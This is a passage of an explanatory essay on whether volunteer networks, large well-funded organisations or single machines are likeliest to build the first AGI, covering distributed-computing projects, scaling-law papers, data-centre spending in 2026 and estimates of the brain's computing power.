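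He didn't build the network. He worked instead on predicting text, which he had argued in 1999 was all a program needed to pass as human in conversation. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because a letter it can guess takes less space to record. His compression programs used small neural networks, and in 2006 he started a public benchmark for comparing compression programs. Today's language models also learn by predicting text, so this work turned out to be closer to mainstream AI than his network was. He originally wanted the network for performance and reliability, but he now worries more about a few billionaires controlling what everyone sees online, and thinks it is too late to prevent that.

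### Whether the network is smarter than its best machine

In 2000 Yudkowsky also imagined AIs on home computers working together, but he expected much less from them. One stage of his plan was the Planetary AI Pool, a central store where ordinary programs with some built-in AI would share what they had worked out. A word processor might discover that people who make regular entries in a document like having the date and time added automatically. It would upload this trick, and other word processors would download it and try it on their own users. The programs could also share more abstract rules, such as looking at cases close to an extreme instead of the extreme itself.

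He thought the Pool could become one of the largest users of computing on Earth. Owners might get only a couple of dollars a month for renting out their spare processing power, and a better AI could be worth more to them. But he did not think the Pool would bring superhuman intelligence much closer. It would apply enormous computing power to "tweaking bits of code", with no more intelligence than the best single machine. He also worried that the AIs would find all the easy improvements in the first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen and people would leave.

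This objection applies only partly to Mahoney's network. In the Pool, every AI works alone, so whatever it borrows has to fit on its own machine. On Mahoney's network, the woman's computer doesn't need to learn about plant diseases because it can find another computer that already has. A million specialized computers could together hold far more knowledge than any one home computer, and the woman could draw on all of it.

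But when a single peer answers a question, better routing cannot improve the answer beyond what that peer can work out. Suppose the woman then asks whether the fungicide is safe to handle while she is taking her heart medicine. The plant peer has information about the fungicide, and a medical peer has information about the drug. To produce a good answer, one of them has to recognize that it needs the other, ask the right question and work out what follows from the reply. Mahoney's rules allow this, since a peer can post questions of its own, but they don't supply the ability. If the peers can break up a problem and combine the results, the network could solve problems that none of them could solve alone, rather than just being excellent at sending questions to the right expert.

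Yudkowsky's plan has a similar later step, in which the AI's modules would learn to connect to each other without people labelling every link. He expected this to produce "a huge leap" in the AI's total intelligence, but thought it might still lack the creativity to do science. Both schemes depend on finding a way to combine separate abilities, and more computers would help only after someone had found it.

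The connections between volunteers' computers also limit what they can do. In December 2007 Ed Porter, a contributor to an AGI mailing list, suggested an "AGI-at-home" in which each PC would learn the meanings of a small group of words. Related knowledge would be kept on the same machine to reduce traffic. People would choose the groups at first, because a system that could choose them well itself would need more bandwidth than home users had. Mahoney had written that the whole point of using so many computers was to do the hard part of the problem. Porter answered that the hard part was almost certainly beyond a network of PCs. He thought an AGI would have to organise huge amounts of knowledge by drawing on all of it at once, while home connections suit work that stays on one machine.

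He still thought the network would be useful for experiments, such as tuning many copies of a small AI or seeing what a community of them could do. John (2007) replied on the list that some cable customers would soon have 100 megabits per second, and was more reluctant to give up the larger aim. Faster connections would speed up the messages between peers, but the problem of deciding what the peers should send would remain.

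### Newer versions of the network

The idea that AGI could come from many cooperating programs has since spread beyond hobbyists' mailing lists. *The gathering swarm* (2025), an article on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, calls it a more plausible route than a single powerful mind. The article describes a swarm of agents, AI programs that can act on their own, each specialised in a narrow task. That is close to Mahoney's picture, but the article doesn't specify who would own the computers, and one company could run the whole swarm in its own data centre.

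Other projects have worked on the parts that Mahoney left to the market. Peers have an incentive to cheat by praising each other. In *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018) proposed a way of ranking people and AI agents that they intended to be harder to manipulate. They worked with SingularityNET, an organisation that promotes decentralised AI. A good ranking would help users find the best peer on a network, but it can't produce a good answer if none of the peers has one.

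*BitTensor* (2020) goes further and proposes a network in which AI systems rate each other. It criticizes the standard tests on which AI developers compete, because they reward large models and leave small, unusual ones with no income. Computers on the network would continuously exchange representations, the lists of numbers that neural networks use internally, and a model would earn money when other models gave high ratings to what it sent. Representations could carry much more detail than Mahoney's plain-language messages and let one model build on another's partial work. Whether this makes the whole network smarter depends on whether the models learn to give high ratings to the things that lead to intelligence.

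Hyperspace describes its *AGI*, a public collection of code and results, as the first experimental distributed AGI system. AI agents on the network run experiments, share their findings with their neighbours and publish the results, and the developers promise smarter breakthroughs as more agents join. This is very like the Planetary AI Pool, with research findings in place of word-processor tricks, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to it too. More agents will try more things, but to show that their breakthroughs get smarter, the project would have to compare a large network with one good agent given the same total computing power.

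### Neurons on borrowed computers

Intelligence Realm, a company of two people, had the long-term aim of simulating a whole human brain in real time. From 2007 to 2010, its Artificial Intelligence System simulated neurons using BOINC, the Berkeley volunteer-computing platform. The first goal was to match the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who had simulated one second of activity in 100 billion neurons, which took fifty days on a cluster of 27 processors.

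The company reported that it had simulated more than 700 billion neurons by April 2009, and it had about 7,000 participants in early 2010. The 700 billion figure counts neurons that different computers simulated at different times, and it would have kept rising for as long as people left the program running. It therefore doesn't show that the project simulated a network larger than a human brain, even though it is about eight times the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons.

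For a brain, the connections between neurons matter more. Each neuron receives signals from thousands of others, and the brain learns largely by strengthening or weakening those connections. Because BOINC's volunteers work on separate jobs, a signal from a neuron on one computer could reach a neuron on another only by going back to the company's server and out again with the next job. A simulation that updates every thousandth of a second needs a thousand such exchanges for each second of brain activity. At one exchange an hour, simulating that second would take about six weeks, even if no volunteer switched off a computer.

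Volunteers could therefore have simulated any number of neurons without producing a brain, or anything that had learned from experience. Even with perfect connections between the volunteers' computers, Intelligence Realm would have had to know how to wire the neurons together. The company had chosen a problem that BOINC handles badly, but this was hard to see from the neuron count, which measured only the part that BOINC handles well.

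### Leela Chess Zero

The volunteers who built Leela Chess Zero had a problem much better suited to their computers. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within hours of starting training, it was beating Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. DeepMind described the method in detail but did not release the program. In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a programmer who had worked on Stockfish, announced an open-source project to reproduce the result on volunteers' computers.

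The program's neural network suggests promising moves in a chess position and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through ways the game might continue. A volunteer's computer downloads the current network, plays many games with it against itself and sends the records to a central server. The project's own machines then train the network to predict the results and the moves that the search favored. The volunteers' computers download the improved network and start again.

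This job splits well because playing the games takes a lot of computing and very little communication. In AlphaZero's training, the program ran its network about 800 times before each move. A game of sixty moves a side therefore takes nearly 100,000 runs of the network and produces a small file. The games are as independent as SETI@home's work units, and games from a slow machine are still useful because the network has usually changed only a little by the time they arrive.

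DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the games and, in the version it announced in 2017, 64 to train the network. The training chips were newer and faster, so the difference in computing power was smaller than the difference in chip count, but playing the games still took most of the computing. Leela's organisers could keep the training, which needs close coordination, in one place and leave the game-playing to volunteers.

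In May 2019 Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish in the final of a leading computer chess championship. Its volunteers had taken over a year to do what took DeepMind hours, though they beat a stronger version of Stockfish than DeepMind had. Volunteers have since contributed more than a billion games.

Leela's success is encouraging about using home computers for AGI, but much less encouraging about volunteers building it first. Leela's volunteers knew that their computers would probably produce a very strong player if they kept going, because DeepMind had already found the method and shown that it worked. Mahoney's volunteers would have had no such assurance. Chess also has exact rules, which let every computer create its own practice material and determine for certain who has won. A home computer that tried to teach itself to run a company or comfort a friend would have no equally clear measure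 of success to learn from.

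## The case for large, well-funded organisations

DeepMind trained AlphaZero first, on its parent company Google's chips, and Leela's volunteers caught up later. People who expect a large organisation to build the first AGI think that whoever can pay for the most computing, data and staff will likewise build it first, and that others will copy the result later.

This argument holds only if spending more money fairly reliably produces a more capable system. The best-known evidence that it does comes from two papers about language models.

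### What more computing buys

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI to see what made the loss fall. They found that the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computing mattered most. If the other two weren't holding the model back, multiplying any one of them by a given factor lowered the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5%. For computing, the relationship was

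L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the computing, spent in the best way. Ten times the computing therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. The relationship held while computing grew a hundred-million-fold. The shape of the network hardly mattered: a very wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

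These returns are poor but predictable, which suits a rich organisation. Before paying for a large run, it can train a series of small, cheap models and extrapolate from their results to estimate what a run a hundred times larger will achieve. Someone hoping for a breakthrough has no comparable forecast to show a funder. Each further 11% improvement costs ten times as much as the one before, so fewer and fewer organisations can afford the next step.

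Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on how to divide up a budget, and this part did not last. They recommended that a laboratory with ten times the computing should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Several laboratories built models along these lines, with up to 530 billion parameters but only about 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and text should grow equally. In one of their analyses, they described the loss as

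L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the team estimated the other letters from its results. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training. A laboratory that only enlarges the model shrinks the second term and leaves the third as it was.

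To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher. Dividing the same amount of computing differently therefore improved the model considerably, but DeepMind needed hundreds of training runs to find the better balance. The best balance also depends on the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, mentions later research in which higher-quality data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

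Both papers are about how well a model predicts text, and neither gives a loss at which a model would be generally intelligent. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

### OpenAI's change of plan

OpenAI had reorganised itself around the cost of computing before either paper appeared. It started as a nonprofit in late 2015, when two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, another founder, told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless. OpenAI (2024) wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 the founders tried to work out how much computing an AGI might need, and concluded they would have to raise billions of dollars a year.

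OpenAI published this account in reply to a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a reason to present a for-profit company as unavoidable. But Musk evidently agreed about the cost. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI, he wrote in an email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI (2019) announced the new company in March 2019 in a post titled *OpenAI LP*. It said it had learned from experience that "the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power", and it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. The first investors could make up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In July, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider, so the system OpenAI's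 staff designed would run on machines Microsoft owned. In October, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019).

Yudkowsky's estimate of the resources he needed had moved in the opposite direction in 2000. Neither he nor OpenAI had a working design to base an estimate on, but OpenAI at least had some experience of systems that improved with more computing power.

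### The scale in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how much computing AI uses, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's company xAI. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4, and roughly 800 times what SETI@home's volunteers computed over the project's lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020.

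These figures are rough. Developers often keep the exact amounts secret, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) pointed out. Epoch AI had to estimate the compute used for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gave a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may have used more compute than Grok 4 without outsiders knowing.

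A developer with few chips can't make up for the shortage by running them longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods go out of date and developers don't want to release an obsolete model. A much larger run therefore needs many more chips at once, or much faster ones.

The biggest data centres have room for very large training runs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites in September, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated the monthly capacity of the largest site in December 2025 and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that figure by the end of 2026.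 Even the earlier site could have done nearly enough computing each month to train Grok 4.

Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the capital spending that four of the largest technology companies planned for 2026. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. The total is much more than anybody spends on building one AI system. It also pays for computing that the companies rent to customers and use in their other products.

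Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, including what it needed to serve its users. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's total. A newcomer with enough money, such as a government, could therefore find many chips that the leaders are not using.

Much less of the money goes on people. A speaker in a talk from STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, said that AI start-ups spend the great majority of what they raise on cloud providers. OpenAI had around 100 employees when it set up its profit-making company in 2019 and about 770 in November 2023.

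### Who was trying in 2020

Most people who were trying to build AGI when OpenAI reorganised had far fewer resources. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched for every active project it could find. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, counted 72 of them across 37 countries and sorted them by size:

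| Size class | Approximate full-time staff | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

The size classes are only a rough guide to staff numbers, because the researchers also considered funding, publications and outside collaborators. The smallest projects were one person's hobby, and the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. Nearly three quarters of the projects were in the two smallest classes, so small teams had plenty of opportunities to succeed if their chances were as good as those of large teams.

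Two of the four large projects, OpenAI and DeepMind, became frontier developers. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts to simulate brains and did not. Size alone was evidently not enough, and what an organisation spent its money on also mattered.

The survey also left out deep-learning work unless the people doing it said they wanted to build AGI, because there was too much to include it all. It classed Google Brain, whose researchers helped invent the network design behind today's language models, as mainly working on narrower AI. Some of the research that led to the current leading systems therefore came from large companies that the survey did not count as trying to build AGI.

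### One training run over many sites

Large companies also distribute training, but over their own machines and cables. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. They use data parallelism, in which every site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data.

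Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* takes this much further, with a design for a training run that uses 10 gigawatts of electricity. That is more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce, and hardly anywhere could supply it to a single customer. Epoch AI describes the run as covering a dozen sites, though the version it works out in detail has 23. Each is next to an existing gas power plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable joins them in a ring. Together they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, or 100 times as much as Grok 4's training. Each step of the training would go like this:

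1. The sites share out a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, and those with more chips take more of it. They have just under five seconds to process it, because the run has to get through about 1.8 million batches.
2. Each site works out how its part of the batch should change the model's parameters.
3. The sites send these changes round the ring and combine them. The signal needs only about 24 milliseconds to travel the distance, but the model has 72 trillion parameters, so the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.
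4. Every site makes the same combined change to its copy of the model, and they start on the next batch.

The exchanges would add at most 5% to the training time. They need links that carry 6 petabits a second, which is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable and 60 million times that of a 100-megabit home connection. The cables and switches would cost about $410 million. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the computing equipment inside them another $150 billion, so anyone who could afford the sites could easily afford to link them.

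Making runs ever larger is harder. The training steps have to happen in order, and a larger model usually needs more of them within the same few months. Eventually the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that three-month runs would start to become inefficient at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times Grok 4's total. It thought the most promising solution was to use larger batches, and so take fewer steps. The 10-gigawatt design depends on these larger batches.

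Epoch AI still expects companies to build very large single sites first. A scattered network has more links that can break, makes the software more complicated and needs permits in several states. It also rules out any future training method that needs more communication than long-distance cables can carry, whereas a single campus can run every method a network can. Companies will probably spread out when they can't get enough power in one place. Utilities hesitate to build for a huge customer that might go bankrupt, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months.

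### State and international projects

A government could spend public money on AGI and order its competitors to stop, which no company can do. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project. Only two projects, one of them the China Brain Project, were based entirely within a government, and both belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

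Others would prefer several countries to build AGI together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests copying Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

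Members' investments and votes in Intelsat were proportional to their expected use of it. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But important decisions needed another 12.5%, which required support from some of the Europeans. If the members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that much, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites. An AGI project could likewise leave the design to companies while its member states owned the result.

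Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that an international AGI project may need to start with a few allies and temporary rules to move quickly, as Intelsat did for communications satellites. The United States would have more reason to share control than it had in the 1960s, because it depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. But AGI would have more military uses than satellites did, so governments would be less willing to share it. Private companies also own almost all the advanced chips, whereas the American government controlled every American rocket in 1964.

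Forethought takes no position on whether an international project to develop AGI is a good idea. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a work-in-progress Forethought note written in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI development and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

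### Objections

An organisation that built the first AGI might gain enormous power over people who had no say in choosing it. The P2P Foundation called this dystopian, and people who design international projects, such as MacAskill, worry about dictatorship too. This risk is mainly a reason to want someone else to be first. It makes a large organisation less likely to be first only if voters or governments act on it.

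Supporters can reply that rules like Intelsat's would limit the danger, but rules can change, as when OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits in its 2025 restructuring. Power might also concentrate less than people fear. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) say it is possible that competitors will soon catch up and existing governments will cope.

Large organisations can set up small internal teams, which partly answers another objection, that they are slow and bureaucratic. Kaplan and colleagues' paper on scaling had ten authors and the Chinchilla paper had 22, no more than the couple of dozen staff that Yudkowsky once wanted. But these researchers could use OpenAI's and DeepMind's computers. A large company can form a small, focused team more easily than an independent team can build data centres like the company's. However, internal teams help only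 with ideas that the company is willing to try, and a team whose managers consider its approach hopeless may get no computing power.

The strategy of adding computing power may also fail. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, MIT Technology Review warned that more computing power was not guaranteed to produce AGI. Systems have become far more capable since then, but Hassabis still lists continuous learning and memory among the things they lack, and making the same model larger may not add them.

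The usual reply is that developers are doing more than making larger text predictors. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a run of the size it designed to go towards producing artificial training data and learning by trial and error. Developers can also use their chips to test new ideas. A company whose data centre can fit 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month can try many ideas that fail before it finds one that works.

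The large companies could run short of money. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their results for the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relayed a Financial Times report. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in that quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Only Microsoft still had a surplus. Google's parent company and Meta planned to sell $180 billion of securities between them to help pay for more building. If investors stopped buying these securities, the largest training runs might stop growing for some years, and smaller organisations would have time to catch up as chips got cheaper. But another large organisation would probably buy the existing data centres.

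## How much computing a human-level AI needs, and whether one machine could be enough

Owning the largest data centres would matter much less if a human-level program could run on one good computer. Volunteers would also be unnecessary, since one machine could do the job without the drawbacks of using a million home computers. Both points would also hold if the program needed a roomful of chips that a team could rent for a month, as in the middle case of Yudkowsky's plan.

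The strength of this argument depends on what the computing is for. Training an AI takes more computing than running the finished system at human speed, and finding out how to build it may take even more. The best-known estimates cover only the computing needed to run it.

### Estimates from the brain

The human brain is the one general intelligence that nobody disputes, so people have tried to work out how fast a computer would have to be to match it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did part of its job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasoned like this:

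1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

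The answer depends heavily on the last step, scaling up. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons instead of by size and got ten trillion. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would be fast enough in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also based forecasts on the date when computers would match the brain. Both men knew that fast hardware is useless without the right program, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the software. But Moravec told Robin Hanson that computing power determined how fast AI progressed.

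Two decades later, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) relies most on a method that counts the signals between brain cells. He reasoned that processes inside a cell affect the rest of the brain only through the signals the cell sends, so a computer model can leave out everything that doesn't change those signals.

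The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thought it most plausible that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals would cross synapses every second. A simple model of a signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP per signal, and he allowed up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning and determining when neurons fire would each plausibly fit within the same range.

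Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He was estimating how much would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. In a summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build it but not whether fewer would do.

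The range could also be too low. The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to the light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which is about what Moravec allowed for the entire brain. Scaling those figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith was very unsure of these figures and gave them little weight, partly because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the job requires. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

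### Which machines are fast enough

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is more than 25 times the speed Anderson gave for the home computers on sale when he wrote about BOINC. The H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, reaches about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Both went on sale in 2022 and newer chips are faster, so a buyer in 2026 would need somewhat fewer chips than the table shows. The table equates one of Moravec's instructions with one FLOP, which is only roughly right.

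| Estimate | Speed (FLOP/s) | Gaming cards | Data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹³ | about an eighth of one | a hundredth of one |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 1 or 2 | a tenth of one |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ | 12 | 1 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | 100 |
| Carlsmith's "unlikely to need more" figure | 10²¹ | 12 million | 1 million |

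If Moravec or Carlsmith is about right, running a human-level AI takes one machine or a small cluster. A project would need millions of home computers, more than SETI@home had at its peak, only if the estimates near the bottom of the table are right. The parts of such a program would presumably also have to exchange signals constantly, as neurons do, and Intelligence Realm's volunteers could not manage that.

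Gaming cards can now do nearly 10¹⁴ operations a second, as Moravec forecast, but no one has written a program that makes such a card a human-level AI. Either he underestimated how much computing the brain does or the software is the harder part, and we can't tell which from his prediction.

The computer also needs enough memory to store the program's knowledge. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needed one byte, they would take up 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card can hold. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation Intelligence Realm hoped to match, could not store the 10,000 terabytes that described his simulated synapses, so his program had to regenerate the connections at every step.

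The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) estimated in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the brain stores much less than this, at most 10 gigabytes. He based this partly on a comparison between a person's knowledge and a language model's. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also come to about 10 gigabytes, and he thought even that rate was rather high. Mahoney's figure of a billion bits per person is smaller, at an eighth of a gigabyte. A card with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge and read through all of it about 100 times a second.

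In 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10-gigabyte figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes was now comfortable saying only that the total was below about 100 gigabytes. A brain near that limit would not fit on his gaming card, but it would fit on a few of them. He kept his overall estimate of a 75% chance that a top gaming PC of January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the program efficient. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft, thought that training one would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because of the memory required rather than the arithmetic.

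### What a lifetime of learning would cost

Like a newborn's brain, an untrained neural network has to learn before it can do skilled work. If an AI had to learn for thirty years, as a skilled adult has, and used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s throughout, the learning would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, since thirty years is about 950 million seconds.

A developer can do this faster than a child if the learning can be split efficiently across many chips. A thousand H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (about 40% of peak), would finish in 29 days. That is roughly 694,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for runs in 2024 and 2025, which would put the cost here between $1.0 million and $2.1 million. At only 25% of peak, the run would take 47 days and cost about $2.2 million at $2 an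 hour.

So a small team with one rich donor could afford it. The price is close to the couple of million dollars that Yudkowsky expected to pay to rent a supercomputer. The calculation would be a twentieth the size of GPT-4's training run, and less than twice what SETI@home's volunteers completed in total. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, used a slightly lower figure for a human lifetime, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and put the cost at about $200,000.

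These figures are as uncertain as the estimates of the brain's computing power they are based on. Thirty years of learning would cost about $14,000 at the bottom of Carlsmith's main range and about $140 million at the top.

They also assume a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, which nobody has demonstrated. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train Grok 4 is 500 times 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to 15,000 years of experience at the brain's assumed speed. If that much computing doesn't produce an AI that can do everything a thirty-year-old can, today's methods are much less efficient than the calculation requires, though nobody knows by how much.

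Brains and language models also divide their computing between learning and working very differently. Byrnes pointed out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as the engineer's next year of work. For AI, he cited an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio would be several hundred million. Some people explain the gap by saying that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died too soon. Byrnes suspects instead that brains and language models use different algorithms.

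### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a far more efficient AI method than today's exists and that somebody will eventually find it. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap to superhuman ability.) His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The same design has let people learn farming, physics and rocket engineering, although evolution did not prepare it for any of them.

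Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories of how the cortex works. Byrnes argues that a programmer could use a correct and complete theory to write software with all the abilities of a human cortex, and that the simulations so far fall far short of this. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered. The scaling laws for language models would be of little use in estimating how much computing that method needs. Kaplan and colleagues found that even an older type of network improved along a different curve from the type that language models now use.

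Byrnes guesses that one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing that went into training language models in 2022. He had GPT-4 in mind, so this is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. An RTX 4090 would take more than seven years at the speed in the table, so one card is practical only if the method needs even less computing. In a footnote, he says he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s instead. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those would finish the training in about two months for under $30,000.

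Byrnes doesn't defend the figure in the essay and refers readers to his 2023 estimate, which reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by making several of Carlsmith's assumptions less cautious. The largest change was a reduction of perhaps a hundredfold, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a computer chip instead of simulating neurons. Byrnes compared this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is vastly faster when the laptop multiplies them directly than when it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication.

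Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly in software struggled to reach full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, although less exact imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The example supports Byrnes's point that an exact copy can use far more computing than necessary. But the programmers who wrote the less exact imitations could see which details of the console mattered for the games, and nobody yet knows which details of the brain are necessary for a mind. Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for the hundredfold reduction.

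If Byrnes is right, home computers would be powerful enough, but there would be no reason to link them, because a volunteer with a few good graphics cards could train the AI alone. He expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* also raises the possibility that someone will discover the "secret sauce" of AI when the hardware to run it is already cheap and plentiful.

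### Evolution's share of the bill

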